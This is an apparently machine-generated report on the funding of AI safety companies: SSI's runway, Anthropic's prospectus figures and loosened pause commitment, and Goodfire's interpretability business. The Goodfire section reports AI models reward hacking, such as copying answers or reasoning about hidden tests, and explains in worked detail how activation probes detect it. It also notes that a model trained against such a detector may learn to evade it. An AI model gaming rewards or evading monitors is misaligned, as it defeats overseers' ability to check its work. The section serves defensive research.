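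Growing demand did not save every company. Lacework, which protected data and programs in the cloud, raised $1.3 billion in late 2021 at a valuation of $8.3 billion. The security company Fortinet bought it in 2024 for a reported price of less than $200 million, under 3% of that valuation. Many founders would be glad to own such a business, but Lacework had raised so much money at such a high valuation that it was a disaster for its shareholders.

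Among startups in all industries, down rounds rose from 5% of rounds in 2021 to a peak of 22% in 2023. Startup closures also rose. Fortune (2023) reported that Carta had counted 543 by late November 2023, against 467 in all of 2022. The third quarter of 2023 was the worst Carta had recorded, with 212 closures. Carta counts only the closures it knows about, so the rise is more informative than the level.

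Closures peaked well after funding did, because companies first spent the money they had. *Space Postman and ATLAS* (2026), a paper on space logistics, cites a survey of 385 venture-backed startups that shut down between 2023 and early 2026. The survey found that 70% had run out of money, a median of 22 months after their last round, though the paper notes that this is usually the last in a chain of problems. If investors pulled back from AI in the first half of 2027, a similar delay would put many of the resulting closures in late 2028 or 2029.

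Space companies had a harder time than security companies in the same years. Investment in them peaked at $15.5 billion in 2021 and then nearly halved, leaving companies that built hardware with large bills and little revenue. Virgin Orbit, which launched satellites from an aircraft, filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after failing to find new funding. A safety company that trains its own large models has costs more like a rocket maker's than a security vendor's. But it usually rents its computing, so it may be able to cut that bill faster than a manufacturer can close a factory, depending on what it has promised its suppliers.

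AI was the exception during that contraction. Fortune described it as apparently the only bright spot for startups in 2023. So safety companies have never been through a period when investors turned away from AI itself.

### Element AI

Element AI sold itself largely on the quality of its researchers. A group that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded it in Montreal in 2016. It planned to turn academic research into products for large businesses, and it raised more than $250 million, mostly in two rounds in 2017 and 2019. Sales covered only a small part of its costs. The company struggled to build a product that many customers would buy, rather than custom projects for each one.

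In November 2020 the business software company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI for a reported $230 million, less than investors had put in. If all of that investment carried an ordinary liquidation preference, the investors were entitled to the whole price, the founders' and employees' shares and options were worth nothing, and any reward for staying would have had to come from ServiceNow.

ServiceNow wanted the researchers, so it kept much of the research group, let many other employees go and wound down the existing customer business. The researchers kept publishing, and some later helped lead BigCode, an open project with the AI company Hugging Face that in 2023 released the StarCoder models for writing code. But ServiceNow now chose the research subjects, and they followed its interest in business software.

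Element AI's case tells us more about research companies that cannot raise another round than about contractions. Venture funding had recovered strongly by late 2020 and other AI companies were raising money easily, so Element AI's difficulties were mostly specific to it. In a contraction there would be more sellers and probably fewer buyers, so a safety company in the same position might get a lower price or no offer. A buyer would also value its researchers for their general AI skills, and one with no particular interest in safety could give them other work.

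### Where the comparison is weak

The academic studies report averages over thousands of companies. There are perhaps a few dozen venture-backed safety companies, most of them founded since 2020, and a few large investors could decide what happens to several of them at once. A 30% fall in early-stage deals is therefore weak evidence of whether any one of them would raise money.

Some backers of AI safety companies have aims other than profit, and none of the studies covers such investors. The mechanism Townsend found could still affect them, because some, such as the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, have money tied to AI. A fall in AI shares would leave those backers with less to give just as more companies asked for money.

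## How long could Safe Superintelligence continue without revenue?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised about $8 billion by the end of July 2026 and had no product. It does not publish its spending. If it increases its computing power tenfold as planned, the money will probably last between one and a half and three years. As a small research group with modest computing power, it could have operated on the same sum for a decade or more.

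### Three rounds and one departure

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Fortune (2024) quoted their promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". In the same founding statement, they claimed that their business model left safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*.

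| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global |
| April 2025 | about $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, with Alphabet and Nvidia taking part |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, as reported | not disclosed | Nvidia |

SSI planned to spend its first funding round on staff and computing power, according to Fudzilla's *Safe superintelligence raises a billion* (2024). Its valuation then rose more than sixfold in seven months, although it released nothing in that time.

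Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. Sutskever refused, and Gross left on 29 June to join Meta's new AI lab. Sutskever became chief executive and wrote to staff and investors that "we have the compute, we have the team" (SSI, 2025). A year later, he wanted ten times as much computing power. Both statements can be true, since a new research result can change what a lab needs, but any estimate of SSI's runway made in mid-2025 would have been badly wrong by mid-2026.

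Neither company has published the size of Nvidia's investment. The $5 billion figure comes from a person briefed on the deal, whom Seetharaman quoted for Reuters, and Bloomberg reported the same amount.

Published totals for all of SSI's funding rounds differ. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion, which seems to include Nvidia's money. The Israeli technology site CTech wrote that SSI had raised around $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would make the total about $12 billion.

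The lower reading is much more likely. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) put the total at $3 billion that month, which matches the sum of the first two rounds. CTech would be right only if SSI had raised another $4 billion in the next eight months without the round being reported. The $7 billion figure may come from adding the second and third rounds and missing the first. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, adds all three rounds and gets $8 billion.

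### The launch that did not happen

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides owns part of SSI, said the company was about to launch its first model. The newspaper Globes expected the launch within days.

About two months later, FutureSearch found that SSI had still released no model, product or paper. FutureSearch had lowered its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%. It also gave a 42% chance that SSI would show the public nothing before the end of 2028. These are one forecaster's judgements about a company that reveals almost nothing, so the exact figures matter less than SSI's record of 28 months without a release.

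Sutskever has softened the original plan a little. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a lab heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. He also said that SSI would concentrate on research and that how to make money would become clear later. The interview appeared on 25 November 2025, eight months before the Nvidia deal, so it is weak evidence about SSI's plans since then. FutureSearch misdates it to July 2026 and treats it as a sign that a release may be coming.

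### Dividing the money by the spending

Because SSI has no revenue, its runway is its cash divided by its rate of spending, ignoring interest. The table assumes that SSI had either $8 billion or $12 billion in the bank at the end of July 2026 and spends at a constant rate.

| Yearly spending | With $8 billion | With $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8 years, to mid-2034 | 12 years, to mid-2038 |
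| $3 billion | 32 months, to March 2029 | 48 months, to July 2030 |
| $6 billion | 16 months, to November 2027 | 24 months, to July 2028 |

Both columns somewhat overstate how long the money would last, because SSI had already been paying for staff and computing for two years. If it had spent half of its first $3 billion, it would have had $6.5 billion left. That would last 26 months at $3 billion a year and 13 months at $6 billion.

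Salaries make little difference to how long the company could continue. Globes reports that it has just over 50 employees. Even if each costs $2 million a year in cash, the total is only about $100 million, so nearly all its other spending must be on computing.

FutureSearch's middle estimate is that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing in 2028. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw.) OpenAI's 2025 contract with the cloud company Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, SSI's computing would cost about $3.9 billion a year, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. This cost estimate combines a forecast with the price in a single contract, so it could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

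More computing power shortens the runway because SSI pays for it continuously, whether it rents the machines or buys chips that soon need replacing. If SSI spent $400 million a year on computing before the Nvidia deal, ten times as much computing power at the same price would cost $4 billion a year. If the new chips do twice as much work per dollar, it would cost $2 billion, still five times the old bill.

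The increase is also gradual. If SSI's total spending was $1 billion a year at the end of July 2026 and rises steadily to $6 billion a year over the following 12 months, the first year costs $3.5 billion. At $6 billion a year, the remaining $4.5 billion lasts nine months, so the $8 billion runs out in April 2028, after 21 months. Dividing the $8 billion by the initial annual spending would have given eight years.

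In that example, SSI would need to start looking for investors by the middle of 2027, about when a contraction following the stock market trouble of autumn 2026 might show up in venture funding. If SSI spent $3 billion a year instead, it could wait until 2028.

SSI could also make its money last by giving up the large computers. At 4% interest, $8 billion earns $320 million a year, about three times the assumed cost of the staff. That would pay its researchers almost indefinitely, unless SSI has signed long contracts that it must pay regardless. It has published no contract terms. Its researchers might leave if they lost the large computers, though. Dina reported that when the Nvidia deal was announced, Levy wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer".

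### Money from a chip supplier

Nvidia is a strategic investor in SSI, with reasons for backing it beyond the value of the shares. Under the deal they announced jointly (Nvidia, 2026), SSI gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, and the two companies commit to work together on Nvidia's future products. SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Nvidia therefore gained a customer from a rival supplier as well as a stake in SSI.

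Some of the money will probably go back to Nvidia. Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors, though neither company has said SSI must do so.

Suppose SSI spends $4 billion of Nvidia's $5 billion investment on Nvidia systems that cost $1.2 billion to make, which is in line with Nvidia's usual profit margins. Nvidia would then have spent $6.2 billion and received $4 billion back, so its $5 billion stake would have a net cost of $2.2 billion. If SSI rented the machines from a cloud company instead, Nvidia would get its money more slowly, through that company's orders.

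Nvidia gains less from financing SSI while chips are scarce, because it could sell the same systems to someone else for cash. In a mild slump, it might have no other buyer and so more reason to finance SSI. In a deep slump, it might be less able to do so, since its own sales and share price would fall. Around 2000, the equipment maker Lucent lent telephone companies billions of dollars to buy its products and lost heavily when many of those companies failed.

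SSI is also one of many AI labs that Nvidia supports. Nvidia announced a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines, another new lab, which plans to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. In 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia hardware. If Nvidia had to choose among these labs, OpenAI's orders would matter far more to its sales than SSI's.

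Alphabet, Google's parent company, is an SSI shareholder too. Reuters reported the investment in April 2025 (*Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*), the same week that Google announced it would sell SSI access to its chips. Having two rival suppliers as shareholders gave SSI some bargaining power. SSI gave up part of that power with what Sutskever calls its "big bet" on Vera Rubin, because moving research software between kinds of chip takes work.

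If other labs cut their orders during a contraction, the price of computing would fall, and each dollar SSI had left would buy more research. This would help SSI only if it still had plenty of cash and had not already fixed its prices by contract.

### Labs that stopped raising money on their own

Three well-funded AI companies gave up on independence in 2024. In each case, a large technology company paid to license the smaller company's technology and hired its leaders and many of its researchers, but did not buy the company. Such deals are quicker than acquisitions and less likely to face a long review by competition regulators, although British regulators did examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection before clearing it.

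| Company | Raised | Large company | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft | about $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff |
| Adept, June 2024 | about $415 million | Amazon | about $330 million | Founders and much of the staff |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | about $190 million | Google | about $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |

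Inflection had raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation nine months earlier. It had a popular chatbot, Pi, but little revenue. Its investors reportedly received 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in, and the remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses. Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, said that continuing to train its own models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, had millions of users, and the remaining company kept running the service with models built by others.

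The three companies were competing with others that could spend far more on computing. A contraction did not cause their trouble, since money for AI was plentiful in 2024. SSI has raised over five times as much as Inflection had, but its plan to multiply its computing power brings it into the same competition, and it could end up in the same position after spending more.

If all $8 billion carries an ordinary liquidation preference, the founders and staff would receive little from a sale at or below that price. A licence-and-hire deal can be better for the researchers, because they negotiate new pay with the company that hires them, while the licence fee goes to their old company and mostly on to its investors. The researchers and investors can then prefer different deals when the company most needs them to agree.

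The largest payment in 2024 was a third of what SSI has raised, but later deals were bigger. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip designer Groq and hire its chief executive, reportedly for about $20 billion. A deal on that scale could repay SSI's investors, but there would be few possible buyers in a contraction. The most obvious are Nvidia and Alphabet, which already own part of SSI, and Meta, which has tried to buy it.

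### Does having no product protect SSI?

The founders' claim that SSI is insulated from commercial pressure is partly right. SSI has no customers asking for features and no competitor's launch to match. It can put nearly all its computing into research, while a lab with millions of users has to spend much of its computing on serving them. In 2025 it also had enough money to turn Meta down.

Globes, without naming a source, reports estimates that some of SSI's investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The valuation makes this plausible. An investor who bought at $32 billion and wants to triple the money needs SSI to be worth at least $96 billion. SSI seems unlikely to reach that value without selling something or convincing someone that it soon will.

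The Nvidia deal also came with something like commercial conditions. Nvidia invested after getting what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's research, and SSI moved towards Nvidia's hardware. So SSI faces commercial pressure mainly when it raises money, and that pressure will grow as its cash runs down. A lab that sells products faces the pressure every week, but it can also respond with sales, as Anthropic has.

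Critics could argue nearly the opposite, that a lab without a product depends entirely on investors' belief in its founder. Much of the record supports them. SSI's valuation jumped without any public result. The company lost Gross, who had handled computing power and fundraising, and still raised its largest round a year later, which suggests that investors were mainly backing Sutskever. Most of the joint announcement's description of SSI is about his earlier work, including AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI.

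Safe Superintelligence's ability to raise money does not depend entirely on faith in Sutskever. Nvidia had seen some of the research and had reasons to invest even if it doubted his plan. Meta's interest suggests that the team would be valuable to other companies even if the plan failed. But an ordinary venture fund asked to lead the next round would get no chip sales in return and might not get the same access to the research, so its case for investing would rest mostly on faith in Sutskever. His departure, or a very expensive training run that produced a disappointing model, could leave the company unable to raise money at any acceptable price.

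Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, has taken a different path from Safe Superintelligence. It released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company admits that Inkling is not the strongest model available and is betting that businesses want one they can adapt, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Once a lab has revenue, investors can use it to calculate a valuation, which may be lower than the lab wants. At 40 times revenue, a lab that sells $50 million a year is worth $2 billion, far below the valuations investors have accepted for labs with no revenue. In a boom, having no sales can protect a high valuation, because investors have no sales figure from which to calculate a lower one. In a contraction, a lab with modest sales would probably find it easier to raise money than one with none, though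 perhaps only at a lower valuation than in its previous round.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of SSI's safety work because they have no paper to read or model to test. They can confirm who invested, roughly how many people work there and who runs it.

The public descriptions of the research are brief. The joint announcement mentions a new direction towards "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", meaning one that reliably does what people intend. According to The Decoder, Sutskever has said that the research concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Neither statement describes a method that another researcher could try.

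Nvidia's inspection is some evidence that the research is serious, since Nvidia has good AI researchers and decided to invest after seeing it. It is little evidence about safety, because Nvidia has not explained what it examined and was looking for a good investment and a large customer. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia had described significant research milestones at SSI, but the joint announcement mentions none.

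Globes cites unnamed experts who believe SSI has built a model that keeps learning after its training ends by changing its own internal settings as it reads. They expect this to make the model safer. The evidence is thin, and includes a social media post by a researcher who had tried a model from a company he did not name.

If the account were true, it would also complicate testing. Evaluators normally examine a model before its release and assume that the released version stays the same. A model that kept learning could behave differently a month later, so they would also have to test how it changes.

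California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. It counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so SSI, which has its American office in Palo Alto, is exempt from that duty while it sells nothing, however powerful its models become. The law also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer deploys it.

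SSI could give outsiders much more information about its work without selling anything, either by publishing its safety plan or by letting an independent group such as METR test an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. Either would cost little compared with its computing bill, and the testing would give future investors an assessment of the research from a group that doesn't sell chips.

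## What does Anthropic show about a safety-focused lab with paying customers?

Anthropic began much as Safe Superintelligence did, with researchers who had left OpenAI, a promise to put safety first and no product. Five years later it took in $17 billion in one quarter from general AI products. The revenue ended its dependence on venture investors. But Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth about $895 billion, and in February 2026 it withdrew its best-known safety promise, to stop development if its safeguards fell behind.

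### Losing the biggest backer

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, of $124 million, in May 2021. The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister trading firm. A single backer had therefore supplied roughly 70% of all the money Anthropic had raised. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

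Anthropic lost very little when FTX collapsed. It already had the cash, and FTX had received non-voting shares in return. The people recovering money for FTX's creditors could sell those shares, so they had no obvious reason to demand a refund. Charities that had accepted grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation fared worse, because some never received money they were counting on and others felt obliged to return what they had received. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, said it would return $1.25 million.

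FTX's bankruptcy team sold its Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid. Most of it went in March to a group of investors that included an arm of Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala. If the creditors had kept the shares, and later rounds had cut the stake to 3% of the company, it would have been worth about $45 billion at the price Anthropic set for its listing in November 2026.

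Anthropic was lucky with the timing, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy and Anthropic soon had richer backers than the one it had lost. Google invested about $300 million around the turn of the year, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion the following September. The episode is therefore weak evidence about losing a main backer during an AI contraction, when such replacements would not be available. It does show the value of receiving the whole investment up front. Some investors pay in instalments, and a company whose backer fails partway through doesn't receive the rest.

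### A $104 billion loss that cost almost no cash

The best figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 2 November version, the first to cover the third quarter.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
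| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Same, without share-based pay and donations | about −$0.6 billion | about +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |

The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures. The third-quarter revenue replaces a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion.

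Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on two items. It spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs far more than computing under multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash expense for matching its employees' donations to charity.

The net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Nearly all of it comes from the accounting for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, a company worth $100 billion might borrow $1 billion from a lender who can swap the loan for 1% of the company. If the company's value triples, the lender's claim is worth $3 billion. The company then reports a debt of $3 billion and a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid out no money. The debt disappears when the lender takes the shares.

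This kind of revaluation accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion third-quarter loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Existing shareholders do end up owning less of the company, but the size of the loss mostly reflects how fast Anthropic's value rose. A fall in its value would have produced a paper profit.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. After spending $482 million on equipment, the company had $3.45 billion left over, not counting new investment. At that rate, it would not run out of money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a close and often critical reader of Anthropic's documents, calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

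### What the computing contracts demand

Anthropic's past cash flow is a poor guide to the next few years because its largest bills are not yet due. About $447.5 billion of its $895.4 billion in contract commitments falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. The rest is due by 2045. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. The total excludes contracts without fixed prices, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

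At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, slightly less than the computing payments due in the first 12 months. After that the payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. The table shows what would happen at three levels of constant revenue if Anthropic had $250 billion after its listing, spent $20 billion a year on other cash costs, raised no more money and canceled nothing.

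| Yearly revenue | First 12 months | Each year after that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter rate) | −$56 billion | −$102 billion | Cash runs out in August 2029 |
| $68 billion (the third-quarter rate) | −$22 billion | −$68 billion | About $7 billion left at the end of 2030 |
| $136 billion (twice the third-quarter rate) | +$46 billion | $0 | $296 billion left at the end of 2030 |

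Anthropic needs to double its sales just to cover the contracts it has already signed. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone, so sales could double within a year. But it signed those contracts expecting to grow, and growth is hardest during a contraction.

Anthropic has some flexibility. About $213.8 billion of the contracts either let it end them or depend on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet. It could also rent out spare capacity, though at a low price if other labs were doing the same. Several suppliers are also shareholders and would probably rather renegotiate than see it fail. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that leases with Google and Broadcom make up nearly a third of the total, and that Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have deals worth more than $100 billion.

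Anthropic warns that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements, which could make its debts fall due early and threaten its access to computing (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also underestimated how much computing it would need, so it was paying short-notice prices in the third quarter.

This is why Anthropic kept raising money despite having positive cash flow, taking in $65 billion in May and $93.5 billion at its listing. Tully notes that it has also begun to buy chips for some data centres instead of renting everything, which requires far more cash up front.

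### Customers who can leave quickly

Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Customers who pay by use have no contract to cancel and can cut their spending by sending the model fewer requests. Anthropic reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September. Much of that growth is only a year old, and the same customers could reverse it just as fast.

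Some customers were already looking harder at their AI bills when Anthropic first filed to go public. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported savings from AI of less than 10%. An AI consultant also told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic's sales kept rising through September, so the complaints had not yet led to a drop in overall spending. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced sales growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

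Anthropic at least has many customers. More than 11,900 had each spent $100,000 or more over the past year, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. A testing company with a handful of AI labs as clients is far more exposed to losing any one of them.

Governments can also interrupt sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both models offline until July. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press reports that the order followed tests by Amazon researchers, who got one of the models to reveal software vulnerabilities and took the finding to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and a major supplier, and it sells rival models.

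Anthropic's principles also led to a dispute with the US military. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The courts have split on that label, and Anthropic warns that the fight could put off other customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had billions in sales to businesses, but refusing would have been much harder for a startup that depended on a defence contract.

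### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it reached a level without adequate safeguards. Several revisions kept this basic design, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

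Anthropic argues that a lab that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The new policy replaces the pause commitment with published risk reports, some reviewed by outsiders, and a roadmap of dated safety goals.

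One of those goals was to build an internal method of breaking Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that was at least as effective as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic said it had met this goal in October, nearly three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). The work seems useful, though Anthropic judged its own success.

Mowshowitz thinks version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced hard limits with whatever arguments Anthropic finds reasonable at the time. He also credits the company for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking its word later (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

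It is hard to tell how far money drove the decision, because sincere worry about careless competitors and ordinary commercial pressure would both lead to the revision Anthropic made. Rivals were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, so competition alone does not explain why the promise became unreasonable. However, by the time of the revision the race had sped up and Anthropic's business was growing faster. A pause in 2023 would have interrupted a small company with modest bills, but a long one after 2026 would leave it paying for computers it was not using, perhaps while customers moved to a rival.

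Anthropic's conduct since its listing is somewhat reassuring. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, it delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). The shares rose that day, although index funds were buying heavily. Delaying a release costs much less than halting development, since existing models keep selling.

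Anthropic may soon face a harder test. It told investors that it might "imminently" reach the point at which, under its policy, AI counts as dramatically speeding up progress. Deutscher reports that the company is considering requiring human approval for some research tasks that its models now do automatically. Amodei wants legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, while Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to pursue such AI on the grounds that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. The two positions are compatible only if the limits apply to every developer.

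In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the broader strategy by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. The military dispute supports his claim about revenue. His claim about influence is harder to check, since rivals may adopt a safety practice for their own reasons.

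### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). The trust kept that power when Anthropic went public, and the listing added a second safeguard, a single share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. That share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

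Public shareholders therefore cannot vote out a board that spends too much on safety. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Its four current members include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and none is an AI safety researcher by profession.

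This structure protects Anthropic from its shareholders, but they are probably not the main source of pressure in a contraction. Suppliers would still expect payment, and customers could still leave. Even if the trustees backed a long pause, the company might not be able to afford it.

### What a seller of safety tools can learn

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for a model that writes code and does office work. The company's reputation for safety may win some of them, but they would probably leave if the model were much worse than its rivals. Anthropic's success is therefore weak evidence that businesses will pay for safety as a separate product.

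If Anthropic's customers spent an extra 2% of their Claude bills on outside safety tools, vendors of those tools would together receive about $1.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Investors valued Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed, at $1.25 billion. For a vendor to be worth that much at ten times revenue, it would need $125 million in yearly sales, or about 9% of the $1.4 billion. Customers of other AI developers would enlarge the market, but developers also build safeguards into their models at no extra charge.

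Smaller companies could copy Anthropic's governance more easily than its revenue. Giving independent trustees the right to choose directors costs little, and Apollo Research has already reserved board seats for people with a similar role. But Anthropic negotiated its terms while investors were competing to invest. A company that asks for the same terms in a down round, with a few months of cash left, may have to give them up to raise money.

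## Who pays for interpretability?

Goodfire, the best-known company selling interpretability, has worked with AI developers, medical researchers and a few large businesses. It does not publish its revenue, and investors have probably paid for most of its research. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, four times its valuation in February. OpenAI was trying to understand a series of security breaches at the time, so that price is a poor guide to what ordinary customers would pay.

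### Finding a concept inside a model

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept, such as a medical term or an attempt to cheat, and call each pattern a feature.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is a good example of the work. In reward hacking, a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly, for instance by copying the answers. The researchers compared the average activations for simple artificial code examples with and without cheating. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and activations far along it are a sign of cheating.

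With three activations instead of thousands, the averages might be (3, 1, 2) for the cheating examples and (1, 1, 0) for the honest ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction, (2, 0, 2). A new text's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A text with activations (2.5, 1, 2) scores 9, and one with (1, 1, 0.5) scores 3. The point halfway between the two averages scores 6, so a detector with that threshold would flag the first text and pass the second.

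The researchers then had to check that the direction meant cheating and was not an accident of their examples. They looked for the internet passages that triggered it most strongly. One was about computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image program that hid information it would need later.

Next they built probes, small detectors that read a model's activations. The probes caught cases that a second AI model had missed when reading the first one's written reasoning, and they worked on data unlike their training examples. Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three strong open models on three common tests of AI agents. Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly, including attempts where a model reasons about hidden tests or reproduces a remembered solution, and it has a product to sell.

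A customer can use a detector to pause a training run or fix the flawed task that rewards cheating. The customer can also change the activations directly, which researchers call steering. In the small example, subtracting (2, 0, 2) from the cheating average gives the honest average. Interpretability can also be used in training, and Goodfire reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) this way. But a model trained against a detector may learn to misbehave in ways the detector misses.

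Goodfire has also traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, according to Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes both its models and their training data. Goodfire then tested fixes that preserved the model's broader improvements.

### Software, contracts and discoveries

The cheapest way to buy this work is Silico, software whose AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. It began as an internal tool. Enterprise customers pay $1,000 a month per user, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Individual researchers can download it, and larger customers can install it on their own machines and buy some consulting, according to the research firm Verdantix.

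Research contracts, in which Goodfire's engineers work directly with the customer, cost far more and can easily reach seven figures. A $1 million contract brings in as much as 83 Silico users do in a year. However, adding a software user costs Goodfire little, while each contract occupies researchers who are hard to replace. Investors usually pay more for software revenue.

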